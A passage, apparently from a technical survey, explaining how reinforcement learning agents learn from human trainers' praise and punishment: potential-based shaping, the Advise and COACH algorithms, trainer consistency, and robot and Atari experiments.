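because each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the final state has a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, whatever route the agent took. The same holds for a walk that never ends, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return from a given state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

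In the corridor, suppose the discount is 0.95 and the middle cell has a potential of 1, while the start and the goal have 0. Stepping to the middle gives the dog 0.95. Stepping back gives −1, which is discounted to −0.95 because it comes one step later, so the loop totals 0. With raw praise, the loop totaled 10.26. Entering the goal from the middle also gives −1, so the direct route totals 0 as well, and the task reward determines whether the loop or the direct route is better.

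A person's praise rarely has this form. For example, the trainer gives +1 for each step forward and nothing when the dog steps back. Potentials of −10.26 for the start and −9.74 for the middle reproduce the praise for the first step and the silence for the return. But the reward for entering the goal would then have to be 9.74, and the trainer gives 1. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

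Knox and Stone tried turning the feedback model into a potential, with $\Phi(s) = \max_a \hat H(s,a)$, and it had little effect. In the corridor it's easy to see why. If the trainer gives +1 for stepping forward in both the start and the middle, both cells have a potential of 1, and moving between them earns −0.05 in either direction. Feedback ranks the actions within a state, but a potential has to rank the states. (Their trainers were teaching TAMER agents, which have no use for a ranking of states, so people may be able to give one when it matters.)

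The guarantee also doesn't cover learning speed. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how much a potential helps depends on the agent's initial action values and on the task rewards. They derive a shift of the whole potential function that can make shaping more effective without changing which states have higher potential.

Dynamic potential-based advice was meant to extend the guarantee to arbitrary advice. As Bahrpeyma explains, it learns a value function from the advice and uses that as the potential. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and Taylor (2020) found a flaw in this method, both in theory and in experiments. Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping, is very close to action biasing. It leaves the reward unchanged, applies the advice when the agent picks an action, and gradually reduces the advice's influence to zero. Because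 this influence fades, the agent ends up with an optimal policy under the method's conditions, even if the advice was misleading. A bad trainer can still slow learning considerably.

### Advise: counting labels

Every method so far turns "right" into a number, and a designer has to decide how much task reward it should equal. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, an algorithm that instead treats each signal as a label on an action and calculates how likely the action is to be optimal.

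Advise describes the trainer with one number, the consistency $C$, which is the probability that a label is correct. Suppose an action has received $n^+$ "right" and $n^-$ "wrong" labels, with independent errors. If the action is optimal, the labels had a probability of $C^{n^+}(1-C)^{n^-}$, and if it isn't, $(1-C)^{n^+}C^{n^-}$. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a \text{ is optimal}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}} \qquad \Delta = n^+ - n^-$$

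Only the difference counts, so seven "right" and five "wrong" labels are worth the same as two "right".

This formula scores each action separately and allows several to be optimal at once. If the trainer has exactly one optimal action in mind, a "right" for that action is also evidence against all the others. The probability that $a$ is the one then becomes

$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}$$

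The agent also has an opinion of its own. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a bell curve for each action value instead of a single estimate. The agent draws a value from every curve many times and counts how often each action comes out on top. If action 1 wins 30% of the draws, its task-based probability $\pi_R$ is 0.3. Advise then multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales them:

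$$\pi(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a)\,\pi_F(s,a)$$

Multiplying the two sources' action probabilities is the right way to combine them when their errors are independent. It also removes the need for a weight like $\beta$, because a source that assigns equal probability to every action doesn't change the result, and one that is nearly certain of an action dominates it.

Take $C = 0.8$ and two actions. Action 1 has two net "right" labels and action 2 has none, while the agent's own experience favours action 2 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The two formulas disagree about what to do:

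| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task-based probability | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Label probability, each action scored separately | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Combined and rescaled | **0.45** | 0.55 |
| Label probability, exactly one optimal action | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Combined and rescaled | **0.87** | 0.13 |

Action 1 gets 0.94 under both formulas, from 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04). The gap comes from action 2, which has no labels and stays at 0.5 when scored separately, because praise for one action isn't treated as evidence that another is bad. Under the separate formula, praise can therefore at most double an action's odds against an unlabelled rival, so a hundred "right" labels would raise action 1 only to 0.46. Punishment has no such limit, and two "wrong" labels on action 2 would put action 1 at 0.78. Under the other formula, those two labels have the same effect as two "right" labels on action 1.

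Griffith and colleagues present both formulas and use the second, so their algorithm gives 0.87. Cederborg and colleagues use the separate formula in their experiments with people and would get 0.45. The second formula learns more from praise but can go wrong when two actions are equally good. If the trainer happens to have praised one of them five times and the other twice, it favours the first action by 64 to 1. The separate formula gives them nearly equal probabilities, 0.999 and 0.94.

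### Tests with simulated trainers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games. Pac-Man had a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost. In Frogger, a frog had to cross a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. A program simulated the trainer, using a list of optimal actions that a person had drawn up in advance. This let the researchers vary how often the trainer gave feedback and how often the feedback was correct. Advise assumes that only one action is optimal in each state, so where several were equally good, they added a small penalty to all but one.

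The rival methods were action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, working from a table of past feedback instead of a TAMER model. The scores below measure the total reward over 300 episodes, averaged over 500 runs, on a scale where 0 is Bayesian Q-learning without a trainer and 1 is the most it could have gained:

| Actions labelled | Labels correct | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
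|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 100% | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 100% | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 100% | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 80% | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 80% | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 55% | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
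| 100% | 55% | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

With perfect feedback, Advise clearly performed best. With labels barely better than coin flips, it gave no benefit but did almost no harm, while the other methods made the agent much worse at Pac-Man. At $C = 0.55$, seven net labels have about as much influence as one at $C = 0.8$, so the agent mostly relies on its own experience. Action biasing did best in one case, Pac-Man with half the actions labelled and 80% of the labels correct. Griffith and colleagues think it helped there because it overweights the trainer's labels.

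Reward shaping caused the loops described earlier. In Frogger, any reward above 1 for a "right" label could trap the agent in an endless cycle. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two cells until the ghost came.

The comparison favours Advise in two ways. First, Advise was given the trainer's true consistency in every case, while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best with perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues found that action biasing worked better with unreliable trainers when the reward for a label was smaller, so some of its drop in performance was avoidable. Second, the simulated trainer made independent errors at a fixed rate, exactly as Advise assumes.

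Griffith and colleagues reply to the first point that the other methods need retuning for every task, whereas consistency is a property of the trainer. They enlarged Frogger to six by six cells with four cars, which gave 33,360 states, and kept all the settings the same. Over 50,000 episodes, Advise still improved on learning without a trainer, while the other three methods made almost no difference. In those three, the trainer's influence faded on a schedule that suited the small game, long before the agent had seen enough of the large one. This is a good argument for Advise, but Bayesian Q-learning tends to become certain too early, and multiplying overconfident probabilities by well-calibrated ones doesn't correct them. Griffith and colleagues also had to tune the exploration of Bayesian Q-learning by hand for each game.

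### People in Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues then tested Advise with people, in the study cited earlier for its findings on silence. The 26 participants played the game before labelling recordings of play on two boards. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move, so it was clear which action a label referred to. A Q-learning agent used the labels, with an assumed $C = 0.7$, while playing 1,000 games. The researchers measured its average score over those games because it always found an optimal policy eventually on these boards.

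A simulated trainer labelled the same recordings using one policy that always won. It approved an action only if that policy would have chosen it.

| Source of the labels | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
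| People told that silence means "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

People's labels helped twice as much as the simulated trainer's on one board and three times as much on the other. The researchers had expected the opposite. The simulated trainer punished actions that differed from its own policy's choice, even when they would also have won the game, while people accepted several good strategies. We therefore can't conclude much about how people would compare with a simulated trainer that recognised every good move, but the result does show that labels from ordinary players are good enough for Advise to use. The separate formula probably helped too, since it allows more than one action to be right.

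The labels had limited influence in this set-up. The agent chose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/1.5}$, so once two action values differed by 10 points, the reward for one pellet, it preferred the higher one by almost 800 to 1. Praise could at most double the odds of an action, which was too little to reverse that preference. The labels must have had most of their effect before the agent had formed clear estimates.

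Telling people that Pac-Man would take silence as approval lowered the scores nearly to the simulated trainer's level, perhaps because they stopped labelling good moves. Telling them that it would take silence as disapproval made hardly any difference. With either instruction, the agent still did best when it treated silence as "good".

### When the consistency is wrong

A designer doesn't know a trainer's consistency and has to guess it. In the worked example, a guess of 0.55 instead of 0.8 reduces the probability of action 1 from 0.87 to 0.39, so the agent follows its own experience. Likewise, Griffith and colleagues found that in both games, with a true consistency of 0.8 and a guess of 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as without a trainer.

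The agent learned even faster when it overestimated the trainer's consistency by assuming $C = 1$ than when it used the correct value. The paper recommends an estimate slightly above the true one but warns that overestimating can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. At a true consistency of 0.8, the first label on a good action has a 20% chance of being wrong, while the chance that most of the first five labels are wrong is only 6%. But an agent that took $C = 1$ literally would drop an action after one negative label and never try it again, so the trainer would have no chance to correct the mistake.

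Repeated mistakes are a more serious problem than a poor guess. Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again in the same situation. Suppose a trainer wrongly believes that an action is good and says "right" five times. At $C = 0.8$, the five labels multiply the action's odds by $4^5 = 1{,}024$, though they contain no more information than one label, which would multiply the odds by 4. An agent that is 95% sure from experience that the action is bad will now take it 98% of the time. Methods that fade out the trainer's influence eventually recover, but Advise recovers only if the task reward makes the agent's own probability for the action small enough to outweigh the labels, which may take a very long time.

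### Estimating how reliable a trainer is

Griffith and colleagues suggested that the agent should estimate $C$ during training. One source of evidence is how often a trainer gives the same action the same label twice. Two labels on the same action agree with probability $C^2 + (1-C)^2$, which is 0.68 at both $C = 0.8$ and $C = 0.2$, so agreement alone can't distinguish a good trainer from one who has swapped the two labels. Agreement also makes a trainer who repeats the same mistakes look perfectly reliable.

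The agent can use the task reward to estimate how often the trainer's labels are correct. If it has found the best action in 40 states by itself, and the trainer's labels are correct in 32 of them, then 0.8 is a reasonable estimate. Knox and Stone describe an early method of this kind by Sridharan, who set the feedback's weight $\beta$ according to how often the agent's own policy and the feedback model recommended the same action. It improved learning in a simulated ball game. Its weakness is that an agent that has just started learning disagrees with a good trainer most of the time, so the method gives the feedback the least weight when it would be most useful.

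Reliability matters even more with several trainers. If trainer $i$ has consistency $C_i$ and the trainers' errors are independent, each net label from trainer $i$ multiplies an action's odds by $C_i/(1-C_i)$. One label from a trainer with consistency 0.9 therefore counts for more than five from a trainer with consistency 0.6. A simple majority vote ignores these differences in consistency. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends Advise to learn from a crowd and keeps its two basic steps, counting labels and multiplying policies.

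### Labels and neural networks

Advise keeps a separate count for every state and action, so a label in one state doesn't affect its estimates for a nearly identical one. An agent that takes camera images as input may never see the same state twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace these counts with a neural network that generalises across states. Their method treats whether an action is optimal as a hidden variable and each label as noisy evidence about it. In simulations, it matched or outperformed the methods it was compared with on average.

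*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural version of action biasing. One network learns action values from the task reward, another predicts feedback, and the agent adds their outputs only when it chooses an action. The weight on the feedback halves about every 6,900 steps. In a simulated maze, a program acted as the trainer and gave positive feedback for any step that reduced the straight-line grid distance to the goal, with a delay of up to two steps. Adding the feedback to the reward helped when there was no delay but gave no advantage when there was a delay. DQN-TAMER did best in both cases. It also kept improving after the feedback stopped at episode 30, whereas an agent that learned only from feedback stagnated.

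This trainer punishes every step of a detour around a wall. Repeated mistakes like this would mislead Advise, so fading the trainer's influence is sensible. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) objects that real feedback leans towards praise and changes as the agent improves, so a distance rule may not represent it well. Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car with a person's facial expressions. The car learned to get through a maze even though the software misread about 15% of the expressions, but this demonstration included no comparison.

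EXPAND, introduced in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021), uses the labels to train the action values directly, without a separate model of feedback, although Knox and Stone's results suggest avoiding this. Suppose the network gives action 1 a value of 5 and action 2 a value of 3. If the trainer calls action 2 "good", the loss is 5 − 3 = 2, and training shrinks the gap until action 2's value at least equals the highest. If the trainer calls action 1 "bad", training lowers its value until it is below action 2's by a fixed margin. Guan and colleagues call this the advantage loss.

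EXPAND trainers also mark the parts of the image that matter, such as the cars ahead in a driving game. The agent then practises on copies of the image in which everything else is blurred. With simulated labels, EXPAND needed about a third less experience than DQN-TAMER to reach a good score in the driving game. In a small study with human trainers, it did better than a version without the image markings, even though the trainers had time to give only 2,026 labels with markings on average, compared with 2,405 without. This result supports using the markings, but it doesn't show whether changing the action values is better than biasing the choice of action.

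Guan and colleagues contrast their loss with COACH, which also connects feedback to the advantage. In EXPAND, "good" means an action is the best one available, regardless of how the agent currently behaves. Once the agent prefers that action, the loss is 0 and further praise has no effect.

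## Policy feedback as a comparison with current behaviour: COACH

TAMER, SABL and Advise give praise different meanings, but all treat it as depending only on the situation and the action. In earlier studies, though, people gave less feedback as the agent improved, as Cobot's satisfied users did. That evidence is ambiguous because a trainer who goes quiet may just be tired. MacGlashan and colleagues looked for cases where people praised an action from one dog and punished the same action from another, which tiredness can't explain.

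### The same step from three dogs

They recruited people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog was supposed to reach a yellow goal as fast as possible without crossing any green cells. They told participants that the dog had already had some training and was now "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed an example of each. A bad dog walks straight through the green cells. An alright dog avoids them but takes a detour that begins with a step to the left. A good dog takes the shortest route around them.

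Each participant watched the dog take three walks from the same starting cell and responded to every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The slider's labels included scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats, with "do nothing" at 0. The dog followed a script regardless of the feedback. Its behaviour was bad, alright or good in the first two walks, depending on the participant's group, and always alright in the third. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the responses to the first step of the third walk, when everyone saw the same step from the same cell and the groups differed only in what they had seen before.

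| The dog's first two walks | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to praise the detour, while people in the other two groups tended to punish it. The bad-dog group differed significantly from each of the others, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. Tiredness can't account for this, since every group had already seen two walks.

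The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger than the evidence for the praise itself. The mean of +9.8 only just passes a one-sided test at the 5% level, and it is far enough below the median to imply that a minority punished the step quite hard. The paper doesn't state how many people took part.

Frustration could also explain the −18.3. Participants in the alright group had already seen the step to the left twice, and those who had punished it may have punished harder when the dog did it again. But frustration can't explain why the good-dog group punished the detour, because they were seeing it for the first time in training. The contrast between the bad and good dogs is therefore the cleaner evidence that people judge an action against what the dog did before.

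Later studies support the same conclusion, though less precisely. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 791 people to teach virtual dogs to go home from any of four tiles in a row. Each dog started next to its door, so the trainer had to drive it away before teaching it to come back. For each participant, the researchers then shuffled the order of the feedback given for each action on each tile and used it to train 1,000 simulated dogs. None of these dogs learned the task, so the order of the feedback was evidently essential. But this task can hardly be taught without changing one's feedback along the way, so the result shows that people can adapt to a learner when they have to, not that they do so by habit.

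Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined ratings that 50 people gave in real time to agents playing three visual games. The same person often gave very different ratings to similar stretches of behaviour. Ji and Chen attribute this to shifting standards, since people may reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to make progress. But their plots don't show when people gave each rating, and careless or late ratings would produce the same inconsistency.

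### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage, $A = Q - V$, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average in that state. Suppose a dog can choose among three actions in a state, with values of 0, 5 and 10. It takes its favourite 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. Its behaviour in later states is fixed, so the action values don't change.

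| The dog's favourite | State value | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action | 0.15 | −0.15 | **+4.85** | +9.85 |
| Middle action | 5 | −5 | **0** | +5 |
| Best action | 9.85 | −9.85 | **−4.85** | +0.15 |

The middle action corresponds to the detour, because it is a clear improvement for a dog that usually takes the worst action but a lapse for one that usually takes the best.

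This kind of feedback also reproduces three habits that behaviour analysts recommend for training animals and people. One is diminishing praise. If the dog takes the best action with probability $p$ and the worst one otherwise, the state value is $10p$ and the advantage of the best action is $10(1-p)$. Praise therefore falls from 9 at $p = 0.1$ to 5 at $p = 0.5$ and 1 at $p = 0.9$, and it reaches 0 when the dog never errs. A trainer who follows this schedule can gradually stop giving feedback without announcing that training is over.

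Another habit is differential feedback, or giving stronger signals for bigger changes. The dog that favours the worst action gets about twice as much praise for switching to the best action as for switching to the middle one, so it can learn from the amount of praise which change matters more.

Trainers should also praise partial improvement and withdraw the praise once the learner can do better. The middle action earns praise until the state value passes 5, and punishment afterwards. This helps most when there are many actions, because a trainer who praises anything better than usual can lead the dog towards an action it has never tried. MacGlashan and colleagues call this strategy "policy shaping", which is also the title of the paper that introduced Advise. An earlier version of their paper states that the two are unrelated, but the strategy conflicts with Advise, which would count early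 praise for the middle action as lasting evidence that the action is optimal.

Bahrpeyma extends the idea beyond human feedback, arguing that any signal defined relative to a learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

The advantage fits the Mechanical Turk data only roughly. An alright dog that takes its usual step has an advantage of about 0, yet that group's feedback was significantly negative. If feedback followed the advantage, the good-dog group would have been the harshest, but it was, if anything, milder than the alright-dog group, although the difference wasn't significant. A simpler rule, such as "praise an improvement and punish anything else that falls short of the target", would explain the three means at least as well. The data are good evidence that people compare an action with earlier behaviour, but only weak evidence that they report anything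 like $Q - V$.

### The update

COACH is based on actor-critic algorithms, in which the critic is usually a learned value function. After each step the critic computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

which says how much better the step went than expected. If $V$ is accurate, $\delta$ equals the advantage on average. COACH removes the critic and uses the trainer's feedback in place of $\delta$.

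The policy depends on adjustable parameters $\theta$. Let $\rho$ be the discounted return that the policy can expect from the starting state. A known result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which $\rho$ rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. An agent can't try every action in every state before each update, so it follows the gradient one step at a time. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and receiving feedback $f$, it changes its parameters by

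$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)\, \frac{f}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The gradient counts every action in a state once, but the agent takes some actions far more often than others. Dividing by the action's probability corrects for this.

The dog in the corridor can use a softmax policy, which stores a preference $\theta$ for each action and turns preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(s,b)}}$$

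With two actions, feedback $f$ for an action with probability $p$ raises that action's preference by $\alpha f (1-p)$ and lowers the other's by the same amount. Suppose the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5 and both preferences are 0, so the dog steps forward half the time. It steps forward and hears "good dog", worth +1. The preference for stepping forward becomes 0.25 and the other becomes −0.25, so the probability of stepping forward rises to $1/(1+e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.62$.

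| Probability of forward before | What happens | Probability of forward after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Forward, praise | 0.62 |
| 0.10 | Forward, praise | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | Back, punishment | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | Forward, praise | 0.952 |
| Any | Silence | Unchanged |

When the dog steps forward only 10% of the time, praising it once for stepping forward changes its preferences nine times as much as punishing it once for stepping back. But it steps back nine times as often, so praise and punishment contribute equally on average.

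Silence has no effect, because an $f$ of 0 makes the whole update 0. So a trainer can stop giving feedback to a dog that behaves well, and it will keep behaving well.

### The condition for convergence

MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy may still be better. The proof has a condition on the trainer. On average, the feedback must satisfy

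$$\mathbb{E}[f] = Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$$

where $v(s)$ can be any quantity that doesn't depend on the action. If $v(s)$ is the state value, the feedback is the advantage, and if it is 0, the feedback is the action value under the current policy.

This freedom makes the condition less strict than it looks. In the middle cell of the corridor, an untrained dog's action values were 1 for stepping forward and 0.2 for stepping back. A trainer who reports advantages subtracts 0.6 from each value and gives +0.4 and −0.4. A stricter trainer who subtracts 1 gives 0 and −0.8. The average update depends only on the difference between the feedback for the two steps, which is 0.8 for both trainers. So the people who punished the alright dog for its usual step could still be good trainers for COACH, as long as they punished worse steps more and better steps less.

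An overly generous trainer also meets the condition, but the dog may learn too slowly for a short session. A trainer who subtracts nothing gives +1 for stepping forward and +0.2 for stepping back. If the dog happens to step back a few times in a row, the praise makes it more likely to do so again. On average, the stronger praise still leads the dog to favour stepping forward, but this may take more steps than the trainer has patience for.

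The condition also applies to the size of the feedback, and a trainer who can only give +1 or −1 can't indicate that one action is ten times as valuable as another.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, object that COACH gives the tenth step of an episode the same weight as the first, whereas the gradient discounts later states through $d^\pi(s)$. They accept that COACH should converge when the feedback is the advantage, but write more cautiously in their conclusion that it doesn't necessarily reach an optimal policy. Their variant, E-COACH, restores the discount. For a dog with separate preferences in each cell, the missing discount should matter little with advantage feedback, because it changes how fast the dog learns in each cell but not which action the feedback favours. It matters more when states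 share parameters, since an update that helps in one state can then hurt in another.

### Delays and eligibility traces

The basic update assumes that the trainer responds to every action before the next one begins. Real-time COACH drops this assumption. It adds up presses in quick succession, as TAMER does. It also applies feedback to the action taken $d$ steps earlier, to allow for reaction time, and lets a single response affect a series of actions through an eligibility trace:

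$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s_{t-d}, a_{t-d})}{\pi(s_{t-d}, a_{t-d})} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The trace $e$ records the agent's recent actions. Each step multiplies the existing trace by $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, and adds the newest action at full weight. Suppose the dog walks from the start through the middle into the goal, and the trainer praises it only at the end. With $\lambda = 0$, the praise strengthens only the last step, while with $\lambda = 0.9$ the first step gets 90% as much credit as the last.

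A long trace also credits mistakes. If the dog had turned back once on the way, praise at the goal would strengthen that step too. Real-time COACH therefore keeps several traces with different values of $\lambda$, and the trainer picks one with each response, for example by choosing between two praise buttons.

MacGlashan and colleagues used this version on a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set $d$ to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds, at the fast end of the usual range of human reaction times. The trace covers slower responses. At its ordinary setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, an action half a second before the button press gets 63% as much credit as one 0.2 seconds before it. Credit fades gradually under a trace, unlike in TAMER, where actions outside the credit window get none. However, a trace always gives the most credit to the latest eligible action, even if the trainer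 meant an earlier one.

### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. It could drive forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. The researchers wrote image features that picked out a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, and the policy computed its preferences from these features. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with buttons on a Nintendo Wii controller and couldn't see what the robot detected.

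Three of the five behaviours were simple enough to teach directly:

- approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near;
- turn away from the ball when it is far and back off when it is near;
- follow the ball.

The trainer taught the other two behaviours by building on simpler ones. For alternating between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer first taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away from it, and separately taught it to do the same with the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot then went back and forth between them. For driving to the cylinder, the trainer used lure training, a technique from animal training. The robot had already learned to follow the ball, so the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then pressed the +4 button. This button used a trace with $\lambda = 0.9999$, which still gives 83% credit to an action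 from a minute earlier, so one press reinforced the whole approach. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

COACH learned all five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including the time to check that they worked. TAMER, with the same image features, learned only the three that the trainer taught directly. It tended to forget old behaviours while learning new ones, and in the alternating task it drifted off course when it should have returned to the ball.

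This is good evidence that COACH can work on a real robot with a fast control loop and crude perception, but it is much weaker evidence about how COACH compares with TAMER. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used differential feedback and diminishing praise, which COACH is designed for and TAMER isn't. TAMER's credit window reached back only 0.8 seconds from the button press, so it could not reinforce the long approach in lure training, and its failure there has little to do with how it interprets praise. The COACH robot also ran a variant that changes the action preferences directly instead of following the policy gradient, because this teaches responses faster. The convergence proof covers the basic update, not this variant with its delay and long traces.

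### How praise can make TAMER unlearn

MacGlashan and colleagues also constructed a case in which TAMER reliably unlearns behaviour the trainer has just rewarded. The robot should stay put whenever it sees the ball and drive forward when it sees only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by rapidly pressing the reward button many times, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward.

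Invented numbers show why. Suppose the model predicts feedback of 5 for staying, because of all the rapid presses, and 3 for driving forward. A single press is worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.6, the new prediction for staying is

$$5 + 0.6 \times (1 - 5) = 2.6$$

which is below 3, so the robot drives forward. TAMER treats the press as a measurement, and a measurement of 1 suggests that the earlier 5 was too high. A version of TAMER that ignores silence would have done better if the trainer had said nothing.

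Under COACH, only the sign of the feedback determines whether an action becomes more or less likely. In the two-action example above, if the robot has a 0.88 probability of staying, a press worth +1 after it stays raises that probability to 0.89. Mild praise has a small effect, but it can't make the action it follows less likely.

A lower learning rate makes TAMER more stable but doesn't remove the problem. At a rate of 0.1, the first mild reward lowers the prediction only to 4.6, but after seven such rewards the prediction is below 3. Trainers would see this effect often if they praised less as the robot improved, as the evidence suggests many people do, and never if they always praised with the same strength.

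### Judging a policy from the outside

An advantage compares an action with the agent's policy, but the trainer sees only the actions. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to give exact advantages, and in practice must estimate the policy from behaviour. Their Mechanical Turk participants had an easier task than most trainers because the instructions told them how good the dog was.

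A few observations are weak evidence about a stochastic policy. A dog that steps forward with probability 0.6 does so three times in a row 22% of the time, and a trainer who sees this might conclude that it has mastered the step. This mistake is fairly harmless for COACH. Misjudging how well the dog usually does in a cell changes only $v(s)$, which can take any value as long as the trainer applies the same standard to every action in that cell. If the trainer stops giving feedback too early, the dog's policy stays the same until its next error prompts the trainer to resume.

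Misjudging what the dog will do *later* is more serious, because $Q^\pi$ depends on later behaviour. Suppose a short path runs along the edge of a garden that the dog should stay out of, and a longer path avoids the garden. The short path is better only if the dog rarely strays. A trainer who overestimates the dog's reliability will praise the step onto the short path even though the long one is currently better for this dog.

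Observers do seem to notice overall progress. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of a simulated cleaning robot and a simulated arm pushing a box of medicine, each at an early, middle and late stage of learning. People's estimates of how much the robots had learned rose from stage to stage. The estimates also reflected which robot was ahead, with the cleaning robot learning faster at first and the arm overtaking it later. But the stages were far apart, and knowing that a robot has improved is very different from knowing how likely it is to turn left at a certain vase. People also explained the robots' learning in human terms. One person thought the robot had divided the room into four quadrants, when it was using ordinary Q-learning.

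In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) went back to these responses and found that observers often mistook exploration for randomness or a failure to learn, overlooked gradual improvement, and tended to equate learning with visible success. This could be a problem for COACH, whose policy is random by design and improves in small steps. A trainer who sees one exploratory error and decides that the dog has learned nothing may go back to praising mediocre actions that the dog has already improved on.

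The agent can help its trainer by revealing more of its state. In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues had a virtual dog adapt the speed of its movements. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Using animal training techniques to teach robots household chores*, moving slowly showed trainers that the dog was unsure, so they could guide it more clearly. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), where people taught a robot with examples instead of praise, the robot's signals gave teachers a more accurate idea of what it knew. The signals improved the robot's learning when it started with a biased belief, but not when it started without one.

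People who can see a learner's whole policy can still fail to find the feedback that would change it in the right way. In the study by Chuang and colleagues, a "brain scanner" above the garden displayed the dog's action values and its planned action on every tile. Even with the easiest type of learner, people succeeded with only about half of their dogs and took about 21 steps, compared with 11 for an ideal teacher. Some participants could also preview how each position of the feedback slider would change the dog's values. They trained their successful dogs in slightly fewer steps but didn't succeed significantly more often. The dogs were Q-learners and the task was deliberately awkward, so COACH might have been easier to teach.

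## Deep networks and feedback in real time

The TurtleBot recognised its ball and cylinder using image features that researchers had written by hand. A deep neural network can learn its own features from raw images, but it has far more parameters than the number of signals a person can give. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from its two most recent screens, which together contain 51,200 pixel values. The part of their network that processes the screens has 76,035 parameters, while a trainer gave only about 1,000 signals in a 15-minute session. Other deep reinforcement learning methods of the time needed tens of millions of video frames to learn a game, far more than a person could rate by hand.

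Two years later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduced Deep COACH to address the same problem in the 3D game Minecraft, using fewer than 100 feedback signals. Its remedies partly overlap with those of the earlier method.

### Compressing the image first

Both methods train an autoencoder before the trainer starts giving feedback. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the image from that list. The designer lets the agent act at random, collects the images it sees and adjusts both parts until the rebuilt images resemble the originals. This step needs no feedback because each rebuilt image is compared with its original. The designer then discards the decoder and keeps the encoder fixed.

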